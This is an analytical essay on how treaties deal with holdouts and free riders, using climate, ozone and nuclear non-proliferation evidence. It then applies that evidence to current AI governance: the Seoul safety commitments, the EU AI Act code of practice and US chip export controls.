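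Economists disagree about how much side payments can do without a penalty. Barrett thinks they have almost no effect by themselves, because the donors also have a reason to free ride. The ozone fund replaced the problem of getting poor countries to cut their use of CFCs with the problem of getting rich countries to pay for the cuts. Dutta and Mateen (2025), in *Climate Clubs, Participation and Efficiency*, are more optimistic. In their model, a club has at most three members without payments, but it can include half of all countries if members pay individual non-members. Full membership becomes possible if non-members can also contribute to the payments, though the same model may have other outcomes with fewer members.

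Nordhaus leaves side payments out of his club because countries could argue endlessly about how to share them. Suppose cooperation among three countries produces a gain of 300, and any two of them can decide how to divide it. They might start with 100 each. Two could then agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, but the third could offer one of them a better deal, and so on. The ozone fund limited this kind of bargaining by tying contributions to the United Nations scale and payments to the extra costs of compliance.

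Payments between members can also make a trade threat more believable. Eichner and Pethig (2015) modelled two groups of countries that differ in their demand for fuel and in how much climate change harms them. Depending on those differences, a threat to stop trading with outsiders could be unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive. In some cases the threat would have kept every country in the agreement, but the members would not have wanted to carry it out. Payments between members could sometimes solve this problem, presumably by compensating those the embargo would hurt most.

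The order in which governments use payments and penalties may matter too. *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas* finds that the best policy in its model is to reward cooperation while it is rare and switch to punishment once enough players cooperate. The tipping-point model suggests this is because a penalty from a small group does little harm to outsiders, while rewards become expensive as more countries qualify.

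### What 600 students did

In theory, everyone may gain by joining together, but people still have to trust each other to do it. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this with 600 students at two German universities, in groups of five. In every round, each student handed in a red or black card to indicate whether they would contribute to a shared benefit. The instructions did not mention trade or climate change. The payoffs came from the five-country model, with high trade gains for half of the groups and low ones for the other half.

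Every group played 25 rounds, divided into five phases. In the first phase, trade was safe whatever a player did, so contributing was purely voluntary. Before each later phase, the players voted on whether to link the two issues, which meant that those who contributed and those who did not would lose the gains from trade with each other. There were three voting rules, with 20 groups for each combination of rule and trade gains:

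- Under the unilateral rule, linkage applied to the whole group if even one player voted for it, and everyone remained free to contribute or not.
- Under the binding agreement, linkage needed three votes with high trade gains or four with low ones, and those who had voted for it then had to contribute for the whole phase.
- The majority rule needed the same number of votes but bound nobody to contribute.

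| Trade gains | Voting rule | Groups that linked, first vote | Groups that linked, last vote | Contributions in linked groups, last phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Unilateral | 80% | 80% | 94% |
| High | Majority, not binding | 35% | 85% | 97% |
| High | Binding agreement | 50% | 95% | 99% |
| Low | Unilateral | 100% | 75% | 72% |
| Low | Majority, not binding | 25% | 40% | 90% |
| Low | Binding agreement | 40% | 75% | 100% |

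With high trade gains, all three rules worked well in the end. They differed when gains were low and contributing benefited a player only if all four others also contributed. In the last phase, 75% of groups chose linkage under each of two rules, the unilateral rule and the binding agreement. But players in the linked groups contributed 72% of the time under the unilateral rule and 100% of the time under the binding agreement.

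Part of that 100% follows from the rules. At least four players in each linked group had promised to contribute, which guaranteed a rate of 80%, so the experiment only tested whether the fifth player would also contribute, and all of them did. The result with high trade gains is more informative, because up to two players in each group were free to refuse and contributions still reached 99%.

The binding agreement was slower to win support. At the first vote with low gains, every group under the unilateral rule tried linkage, compared with 40% under the binding agreement. Yet the groups that could make a binding agreement earned more on average even in that phase, about 11.7 tokens a round against 10.8. Groups that linked without commitment often failed to coordinate, and in 15 of 18 such failures, the group either kept failing or went back to voluntary contributions. Many groups that had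 hesitated to make a binding agreement tried it later.

They hesitated even though a vote for the binding agreement carried little risk and could bring a large gain. Their beliefs about other players may explain why. In a questionnaire after the game, those who had never played under a binding agreement expected others to behave much the same with or without linkage. Players were also more likely to vote for the agreement at first if the others in their group had contributed little in the opening round. Some groups may need to see voluntary cooperation fail before they accept a binding commitment.

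*Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg 2022), the journal version of the study, concludes that success requires both a majority and a commitment by that majority. The majority-rule results support this: when gains were low and the vote was not binding, only 40% of groups were using linkage at the end. Players could tell from the vote what others intended to do, but not whether they would do it.

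### What identical players and small stakes leave out

In the experiment, the computer held players who had voted for the agreement to it for five rounds, and everyone saw the results of each round. Governments can cheat in secret, as Iraq did under the NPT, or withdraw after a few months' notice. Barrett and Dannenberg reply that international law obliges states to keep the treaties they have joined. Most governments usually do, but the experiment measures the value of a reliable promise and does not show how to get one from a government that wants to cheat.

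The players were also identical, so they had the same reasons to join and were equally important. Among real states, the last holdouts are often those with the most to lose from joining or the least need for trade with members. Reaching a tipping point calculated for an average country may therefore bring in most outsiders but not the few that matter most. Large differences between countries can also make agreement easier. The simulation study *Side payments* finds that payments help to build climate clubs because countries differ so much that those that value cooperation most can pay those that can provide it cheaply. The sums in that study run from tens to hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

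A token was worth four cents, and a typical student left with €12 to €20. Someone who wrongly trusted the group lost at most 60 cents in that round. A leader who gives up a weapon and misjudges the neighbours' intentions may lose a war, so leaders will probably demand much stronger assurances before taking that risk. Small stakes make it easier to study how people coordinate, but researchers cannot learn from them how much security a government would give up for trade.

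The risk is also additive in both the experiment and Nordhaus's model, so one missing contribution does limited harm. Nordhaus mentions a different case, in which damage becomes unlimited once total emissions pass a certain level. Several combinations of countries might then be able to prevent the disaster, and each country would prefer to leave the work to others. A weakest-link risk can be prevented only if every country acts. A holdout would then have a strong reason to join if it feared the disaster as much as the others did. If it did not, it could demand almost any concession for joining, because the members' efforts would be worth little without it.

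## Statistical studies of what changed states' behaviour

Experimenters can assign students to play under different rules, but governments choose which treaties to join, so every statistical study of a treaty has to deal with the selection effect.

### Whether good compliance proves anything

In the early 1990s a group of lawyers and political scientists noticed that states keep most of their treaties even though hardly anyone punishes breaches. They concluded that breaches usually come from unclear wording, weak administration or economic upheaval, and that help and openness work better than penalties. The ozone treaty seems to support this view, since its members had never suspended another member by 2022, according to a World Bank working paper, *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2023).

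Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that this record of compliance may reflect the treaties states choose to sign. They imagine a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75%. She finds that its orchestras make about as few mistakes in concert as those in a rival district that kept up its funding, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But her district's orchestras have probably just switched to easier music. Similarly, states may comply because they sign treaties that ask little of them. Compliance rates don't measure what Downs and colleagues call the depth of cooperation, which is how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

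In their model, two countries each charge a 100% tariff and agree to cut it by the same amount. Either can gain by cheating until the other raises its own tariff again. A 5% cut will hold if the punishment lasts for two periods. Deeper cuts make cheating more tempting, so they need longer punishments, and even a permanent return to high tariffs cannot support a cut of more than about 37%. Governments that are unwilling to punish each other will therefore agree only to small cuts, which they will then mostly keep.

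Arms control offers some support for the view that states comply mainly when a treaty requires little change. The 1979 SALT II agreement let the United States and the Soviet Union increase their nuclear weapons by 50–70% by 1985, roughly what both already planned. The 1922 Washington naval treaty was far more ambitious, and its signatories often broke it. Two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and Japan cheated systematically. Downs and colleagues admit that the arms treaties at the end of the Cold War made deep cuts without penalties. But the Soviet Union was collapsing, so its earlier build-up is a poor guide to what it would have done without the treaties.

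They also class the Montreal Protocol as shallow, because most of the cuts in CFC emissions came before states ratified it. This classification is more convincing for the original target of halving CFC use in rich countries than for the later phase-out. China's CFC consumption had been growing fast, so ending it was a large change. The treaty also encouraged companies to develop cheap substitutes, so by the mid-1990s a government might have given up CFCs willingly only because the treaty had made doing so affordable.

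### Whether one ratification led to another

The tipping-point model predicts that each new member gives the remaining outsiders more reason to join. Wagner (2016) tested this in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, using the dates when states ratified the Montreal Protocol. In Wagner's model, every government decides in each period whether to join or wait, and membership becomes more attractive over time. Economists call the governments' decisions strategic complements if a new member leads others to join sooner, and strategic substitutes if it lets them wait and free ride.

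Wagner found that ratification by some states strongly encouraged others to ratify. *The Participation Dilemma*, a survey of research on environmental treaties by Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa, reports that this effect shortened the average time to ratification by 12%, or 208 days. Those figures imply that the average state would otherwise have taken almost five years. Trade was the strongest reason for the effect, shortening the wait by 11%. Concern for reputation, links to other issues and a sense of fairness also contributed.

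Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg studied the same treaty in 2003 and rejected free riding as the reason some states had not ratified. Wagner's result agrees, since free riding would make states less likely to ratify when others did, and Wagner found the opposite. But the 2003 study found little sign that states influenced each other at all.

The difference may come from what each study measured. Beron and colleagues looked at whether states ratified, while Wagner looked at when. If states ratified a treaty at an even pace over ten years, and mutual influence brought every ratification forward by 208 days, only about 6% of states would move from after a given cut-off date to before it. A yes-or-no study could easily miss an effect that a study of dates could detect. The result also depends on which states a researcher expects to influence each other. A model that links each country to its main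 trading partners will miss a government that copies its neighbours.

Wagner's method could also produce the opposite error, in which a shared cause looks like influence between governments. When the ozone treaty's members agreed on the Multilateral Fund in 1990, they made joining more attractive to every developing country at once. The ratifications that followed would have come close together even if no government had paid attention to the others. Unless the model fully accounts for that increase in the value of membership, its estimate of the influence of earlier ratifications will include some of the fund's effect.

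More recent research has extended the approach to other treaties. *Bandwagon Effects in International Environmental Agreements* (Werth, Russo and Sanches, 2024) modelled global environmental treaties from 1980 to 2020, allowing countries to differ and to withdraw. In its simulations, full membership came sooner when measures strengthened complementarity, the degree to which one country's membership makes joining more attractive to others. *An empirical analysis of participation in international environmental agreements* (Bellelli, Scarpa and Aftab, 2023) stresses the importance of early ratification by key countries. An earlier version of that study, covering 258 agreements, estimated that a state's probability of ratifying rises by as much as 80% if all its neighbours ratify. However, neighbours often share the same problems and politics, so they may act alike without influencing each other.

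### Trade bans, money and thresholds across many treaties

Another way to separate the effects of trade and money is to compare treaties that contain a mechanism with treaties that lack it. In 2002 the economist Eric Neumayer examined six environmental treaties and 175 countries. Bellelli and colleagues report that a country's level of trade helped to explain whether it ratified the three treaties that restrict trade (the Montreal Protocol, CITES and the Rotterdam Convention on hazardous chemicals), but not the other three, which included the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. If trading nations were more cooperative in general, trade should have mattered for all six. The result fits the explanation that countries with trade to lose join treaties that restrict trade, although the comparison is small, with only three treaties of each kind.

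In a larger sample of 220 treaties and 162 countries, Spilker and Koubi found that states were more likely to ratify treaties that offered developing countries financial or technical help. A study of 55 agreements found more ratifications for treaties with precise targets and a minimum participation clause. A third study, of 200 agreements, found that tighter obligations deterred states from joining, but stricter monitoring and enforcement did not.

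These comparisons cannot fully control for how demanding each treaty is, because nobody has a good measure of that. Negotiators also choose a treaty's features partly by how they expect states to respond. They may offer money mainly when they expect developing countries to refuse without it, as they did with India and China. Funds would then be attached to treaties that countries were already reluctant to join, and a simple comparison would make the funds look less effective than they are.

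### What trade agreements did to CFC use

After most states had joined the Montreal Protocol, trade agreements could still affect how they behaved as members. Lundberg and colleagues studied 265 regional trade agreements signed after 1987. They followed each signatory from three years before signature to three years after, which gave them 874 seven-year histories. They then compared each signatory's reported use of each chemical with the Protocol's limit. Forty-four of the agreements required signatories to control ozone-depleting substances or comply with the Protocol. The earliest of these, including the North American Free Trade Agreement, took effect in 1994.

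After countries signed an agreement without an ozone clause, their CFC consumption rose relative to the limit by about 70%, or 980 tonnes weighted by damage to ozone, and their halon consumption rose relative to the limit by about 37%. On average, the countries were still within their limits, but by a smaller margin. Agreements with an ozone clause had no such effect on halons, and the margin grew for CFCs and two solvents.

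The measure needs care because the limits were falling. If a country's limit drops from 100 tonnes to 50 while it goes on using 20, its margin shrinks from 80 tonnes to 30. Adjusting for calendar years would help remove this effect. The paper's main model does not do this, though Lundberg and colleagues report similar results when they do. The consumption figures come from governments, so they would leave out secret production like that of the Chinese foam makers' suppliers.

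Ozone clauses that a trading partner could enforce through formal dispute settlement worked no better than those it could not. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that few countries were in breach, so partners had little reason to use dispute settlement, and that the Montreal Protocol was already binding. The selection effect is another possible explanation, because governments may accept an ozone clause when they already plan to cut their use of ozone-depleting substances. Comparing each country with its own earlier record controls for lasting differences between countries, but not for a change of plan around the time of signature.

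States in trade agreements also ratified the treaty's amendments faster. Belonging to an agreement raised a state's chance of ratifying the London Amendment in a given year by 36–45%, and ozone clauses raised it by a further 22–30%. These clauses appeared four years after the amendment, so they can only have influenced states that ratified late. They also did nothing to stop a shift to HFCs, which the treaty did not yet control. Each 1% reduction in the limit on HCFCs, an earlier group of substitutes, came with an increase of about 0.2% in HFC emissions.

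### Whether the NPT restrains its members

Verdier found that states in long-running rivalries were much less likely to ratify the NPT. The states outside it therefore included many with strong reasons to want a bomb, which makes the treaty look more effective than it may be. In a hypothetical world of 100 states, ten want nuclear weapons. Eight of those ten stay outside a treaty, as do ten of the other 90. Half of the states that want the weapons start a programme, whether or not they are members, so the treaty has no effect. Even so, 4 of the 18 outsiders (22%) have a programme, compared with 1 of the 82 members (1.2%).

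A researcher who knew which states wanted the weapons could compare members with outsiders among those states alone. Four of the eight outsiders and one of the two members in that group started programmes, which is half of each. Real governments hide such wishes, so the researcher has to estimate them from publicly observable facts.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu's *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) tests whether the NPT reduces the pursuit of nuclear weapons. Using data for each country in each year, it estimates how likely a country was to ratify the treaty, given its characteristics, and matches members with similar non-members. The estimated probability that a country would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% outside the treaty and 1.14% inside it, a reduction of more than four-fifths. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, published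 by CSIS, a Washington research institute, describes this result as the most credible statistical answer so far.

Of 13 earlier statistical studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed, six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

Matching is only as reliable as the measure of what governments want. CSIS points out that a state planning a bomb has strong reason to hide its interest, so some difference between members and outsiders probably remains undetected. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that this hidden difference would have to be very large to reverse their finding. CSIS still doubts that statistics can ever settle the question, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the treaty.

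A member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has more reason than an outsider to conceal a weapons programme, because the programme would violate the treaty. If researchers miss more programmes among members than among outsiders, as they might have missed Romania's, they will overestimate the treaty's effect.

The number of programmes is also small. In a sample of 3,000 years of membership, a rate of 1.14% would mean about 34 years of weapons activity, which could come from two countries with 17-year programmes. Historians often disagree about when a programme began or ended, and changing the dates for a few countries can change the result.

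Even a correct estimate of the NPT's effect would not show how membership restrains a state. CSIS describes governments that inherited the treaty and would rather not be in it, but fear that expelling inspectors would cause alarm. Kaplow (2015) found that a state's record of joining nuclear agreements affects whether other governments will accept the burden of acting against it if it seeks a bomb. The estimated effect of the NPT may therefore include the effect of threats that came with membership.

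### Sanctions that work before anyone imposes them

Selection can also make an effective threat look like a failure. Suppose ten governments consider building a bomb, and the United States threatens to punish any that try. Eight depend on American trade or protection and drop the idea. The other two have little to lose, so they go ahead and continue despite the sanctions. A study of the sanctions actually imposed would find that they failed in both cases, even though the threat had worked on eight of the ten governments.

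Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that the threat of American sanctions has deterred states from starting nuclear weapons programmes since the late 1970s. Congress made the threat more believable by passing laws that required penalties for states that sought nuclear weapons. According to Miller's summary of the research, nearly a dozen countries started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple did so in the following decades. States that depended more on the United States were more likely to abstain. On Miller's account, the programmes that did begin belonged to isolated governments, which sanctions could hurt but not stop.

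The fall in new programmes is large, but it has other possible causes. Reviewers in a 2019 roundtable from H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for historians and political scientists, objected that Miller pays too little attention to limits on the supply of nuclear technology. The Nuclear Suppliers Group began restricting exports in the same decade as the new laws, so comparing the number of programmes before and after cannot separate their effects. Another reviewer thought Miller neglected the Soviet Union, which was working with the United States against proliferation. The link between dependence on the United States and not starting a programme is better evidence, because supplier controls should have obstructed isolated states as well. But the most dependent states were often US allies, and may have abstained because the United States protected them.

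The policy also relies on conditions that can change. Bell and colleagues (2023) count deterrence by sanctions among its achievements and list American material power first among its foundations. CNAS (2019), a research group in Washington, warned that the United States had repeatedly punished adversaries even after they limited their nuclear programmes, and that sanctions would become less effective if this continued. Iran's experience since then has made the warning more serious. Miller (2024), in *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine*, saw many reasons to expect the risk of proliferation to grow but judged the outlook less dire than it seemed, partly because governments had managed several of the same pressures before.

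### Attacks on nuclear facilities

Military strikes raise the same problem, because governments do not choose their targets at random. Fuhrmann and Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. States were more likely to attack when they believed the target might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. Fear of retaliation or international criticism did not explain which attacks went ahead.

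The governments under attack were therefore unusual to begin with. If a government keeps trying to build a bomb after an attack, the attack may have strengthened its determination, or the attacker may have chosen it because it was already determined. Iraq after 1981 could fit either explanation. According to an analysis published by Harvard's Belfer Center, Israel's strike set off a much more focused Iraqi effort, which would support the first explanation. The analysis also distinguishes a strike on one research reactor from strikes on a state that is mastering the whole process of making nuclear fuel, since the delay is likely to differ. That limits how much Iraq's experience can reveal about Iran's.

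*Attacking the Atom*, by Kreps and Fuhrmann, examines how bombing affects proliferation. There are fewer cases for this question, because attacks that governments only considered cannot show the effects of bombing. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts little more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which states without nuclear weapons suffered attacks on their nuclear sites or materials. If there had been 12 attacks and the target had given up its programme after six of them, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying success rate would run from about 21% to 79%. Even that interval is too narrow, because it treats the attacks as independent, although Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished reactor at Bushehr several times in a single war.

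### Where the numbers and the case histories disagree

The ozone studies estimate effects on the average state, but the treaty's success depended on a few large ones. A statistical model of ratification normally gives Monaco and China equal weight. An average delay of 208 days would have mattered little in most small countries, but a much longer one in China or India could have undone much of the treaty's effect. Wagner's evidence that trade sped up ratification is therefore consistent with DeSombre's argument that money persuaded the large producers to join. The statistics describe what influenced most members, but the case histories are better evidence about the states that were hardest to persuade.

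The case histories and the statistics disagree more seriously about the NPT. In the case histories, the treaty seems to do little by itself. Mexico did not want a bomb, South Korea kept seeking the means to make one after it ratified, and Iraq built a secret programme as a member. Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate suggests a large effect. Part of the gap arises because the famous cases leave out members that dropped the idea of a bomb for fear of inspectors, while the statistics include those states' uneventful years. But some of the effect attributed to membership in the statistics was due to American pressure, as the history of South Korea shows. The treaty probably restrained more states than the famous cases suggest, but its effect was probably smaller than the estimated four-fifths reduction.

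Miller's argument that sanctions deter new programmes but do not stop existing ones fits Pakistan and North Korea, which both carried on under sanctions. It fits Taiwan less well, because Taiwan shut down its main research reactor under American pressure in 1988, long after its programme had begun. Taiwan depended heavily on the United States, so dependence may matter even after a programme starts. Libya is a harder case for the argument, because it was isolated from the United States and still gave up its programme in return for relief from sanctions.

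Statisticians have even less to compare with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Only four states are outside it, and most members never had a stockpile, so their compliance is weak evidence of the treaty's effect. A study limited to states that had chemical weapons or wanted them would avoid this problem but include few countries. Researchers would also have to rely on states' own declarations, and those of Syria and Libya turned out to be false.

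## Observed practice: how current AI rules treat those who stay outside

No treaty limits the development of frontier models, the most capable AI models, so no state or company can yet stay outside one or break it. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals by Scholefield, Martin and Barten, found that many other international efforts rest on voluntary promises or broad principles. However, companies and states have refused, ignored or evaded some partial arrangements: a set of company promises, a European law with a voluntary code attached, and American controls on chip exports.

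### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had arranged. The total had risen to 20 by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would test its models for severe risks and what it would do if it found them. The UK government announced that, in the extreme case, the companies would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce.

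Twelve of the 20 signatories have published a framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the research organisation METR, which tests AI models. IBM and Samsung published something narrower. The other six (01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai) had published nothing. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) notes that none of the three Chinese signatories had produced a framework. The commitments set no penalty for failing to publish one.

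DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, never signed, but other rules apply to them. In December 2024 both joined 15 other Chinese companies in a separate pledge to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. Chinese law also requires providers of public-facing AI services that could influence opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment. Zhang and colleagues caution that these rules mostly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but has not published the results.

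The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine companies, using grades from a panel of seven outside experts. The institute campaigns for stricter AI rules.

| Company | Seoul commitments | Framework published | EU code of practice | Overall safety grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Yes | Signed | C+ |
| OpenAI | Signed | Yes | Signed | C |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | Yes | Signed | C |
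| Meta | Signed | Yes | Refused | D+ |
| Z.ai | Signed | No | No public position | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not signed | No | No public position | D− |
| xAI | Signed | Yes | Safety chapter only | F |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | No | No public position | F |
| Mistral | Signed | No | Signed | F |

Mistral signed both documents and came last, even though signing counts towards the grade, while Meta refused to sign the European code and came fourth. The top three companies signed both, but they may well have been the most careful before they signed, which is the selection effect again.

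Publishing a safety framework is an easy standard to meet. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored 54%. Many of the frameworks say that a company "may consider" a step such as pausing development, so an outsider cannot tell whether it has kept its word. High compliance with such promises would reveal little about how much they had changed companies' behaviour, as Downs and colleagues warned about treaties.

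The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous thresholds, and that some of them have made pausing depend on what competitors do. A company that has made no pledge can therefore weaken its competitors' commitments.

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. Each made this conditional on other well-resourced companies, in both China and the United States, stopping at the same time on terms everyone could verify. This condition is somewhat like a treaty's minimum participation clause, except that a treaty specifies how many must join, and everyone can see when they have. The companies have not defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it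 or who would decide.

### The European code and the law behind it

The European Union's AI Act is binding. Its rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, place extra duties on the most advanced ones and took effect on 2 August 2025. Three weeks earlier, the European Commission had published a voluntary code of practice with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that signs the code can follow it to show that it complies with the Act.

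The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta declined to sign, and its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the AI Act (Euronews, 2025). xAI signed only the safety chapter, calling other requirements harmful to innovation and the copyright rules an over-reach (The Decoder, *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

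Neither company escaped the law by refusing. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that does not follow the code must show by other means that it complies, for instance by comparing its own measures with those in the code. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, because officials know less about what it is doing. The ozone treaty similarly exempted non-parties that proved their compliance. The EU's position is stronger in one respect, because a government has to consent to a treaty, while the EU can impose its law on any company that wants to offer a model there. A foreign provider must first appoint a representative in the EU. Publishing a model free of charge removes some duties, but not those that apply to the most advanced models.

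This pressure works only on developers that want access to the European market. A developer that trains a model elsewhere and never offers it in Europe has nothing to lose there, like a country in Barrett and Dannenberg's model that gains nothing from trade with members.

The Commission gained the power to investigate and fine providers only on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €100 billion risks a fine of €3 billion. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Both companies had signed the whole code.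 The Commission was responding to the incidents rather than to whether the companies had signed, and four months of enforcement is too short to show whether refusing the code has had consequences for Meta.

Enforcement could also provoke retaliation. In July 2026, after the EU announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a law other than the AI Act, President Donald Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price", as Soares (2026) recounts in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. A company that resists European rules may therefore have the support of a powerful government. The AI Office is small by comparison, with 145 staff that month, including 34 in its compliance team and 38 working on AI safety.

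### American chip controls and the compute gap

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. These restrictions are the closest AI equivalent to the nuclear supplier controls. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of such chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of them. The Netherlands and Japan, which make essential chip-making machines, added their own restrictions in 2023.

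The strongest evidence that China remains short of computing power comes from satellite images, company disclosures and chip data. *Huawei Horinger* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs on chips from the Chinese company Huawei and has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of computing power. The site is one of the largest in China, but it has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026).

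According to Epoch AI, a Google site held the world record in August 2024 with about 80,000 H100-equivalents, a level Horinger had reached about 27 months later. The record has doubled roughly every seven months since August 2024. That is almost four doublings in 27 months, or a 14-fold increase, which matches the 7% figure. Epoch AI expects Horinger to grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. If the record kept doubling at the same pace, Horinger would by then have fallen to about 3% of the record.

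Huawei also makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. Its main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's advantage in usable memory will shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production grows, but that the computing power Nvidia gets from each gigabyte will rise from almost three times Huawei's to nine times. Together, these put Nvidia's total computing power at roughly 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

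These figures show that the gap is large, but not how much of it the controls caused. Nvidia was far ahead before 2022, and nobody can observe how fast Huawei would have grown with free access to foreign machines and memory, or how much it would have sold if Chinese customers could have bought Nvidia's best chips.

But DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Answering users' requests is easier than training, in which thousands of chips must work closely together for weeks. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether DeepSeek trained its V4 model on Huawei hardware, and whether the Chinese company Meituan really trained a model with a trillion parameters (the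 adjustable numbers that determine what a model does) on 50,000 domestic chips. If Meituan did, Chinese chips are already good enough for training large models, and the main problem is that there are too few of them.

The United States can also narrow the gap by allowing more chip exports. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the American government received a quarter of the revenue. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, warned that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until at least 2028 or 2029.

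### Smuggling and rented computing power

Chips also reach China illegally. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged it. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls and was strengthening its safeguards (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Senators also asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

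The testimony is good evidence that smuggling happens, because Huang had strong commercial reasons to deny it, but it does not show how many chips are smuggled. CNAS, a Washington research group, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its central figure. Such a wide range reflects how little anyone knows about the quantity. If the central figure is right and most of the chips were comparable to an H100, that one year's smuggling could have involved more computing power than Horinger has now.

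A Chinese company can also leave the chips abroad and use them over the internet. Mollman writes that American lawmakers worry about this as well as about middlemen in Southeast Asia. Khan's customers needed someone to ship them the centrifuges, but rented computing power involves no shipment for customs officers to intercept. A government that wants to stop such rentals has to make data-centre owners check who their customers are.

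### A penalty that joining would not lift

A country could avoid the ozone treaty's trade ban by joining the treaty, and the nuclear suppliers' 1992 restrictions by accepting full safeguards. China has no agreement it could sign or safety standard it could meet to have the US chip controls lifted. The controls are meant to deny technology to a rival, not to enforce a rule that the United States also follows. When Trump relaxed them in 2025, he did so on the condition that the US government receive a share of the sales revenue.

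Verdier's model of the nuclear treaty helps explain why this matters. In the model, a state joins if the reward for joining plus the penalty for staying out is at least the weapon's net value (a + d ≥ z − c). If the state would suffer the same penalty after joining, d no longer affects its choice and the condition becomes a ≥ z − c. In the earlier example, with z at 10, c at 3 and d at 2, the reward needed for the state to join rises from 5 to 7.

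Denial may still make an agreement easier by raising c, the cost of building the weapon. If it raised the cost from 3 to 5, the necessary reward would fall back to 5. Over time, denial could have the opposite effect, because customers who cannot buy from Nvidia give Huawei the money and experience to improve its own chips. Once China can supply itself, an offer to lift the controls will be worth much less. Four years of chip controls are evidence about how far suppliers can slow a determined state, but not about whether exclusion makes a state accept limits on AI, since nobody has offered China that exchange.

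### Models that nobody can recall

China is short of chips, but its models lag less than its data centres do. The best open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run or modify, are Chinese. In December 2026 they trailed the strongest public American models by some months, while Horinger trailed the largest data centres by more than two years. American companies also have stronger models that they have not released, so the full gap between the models is larger.

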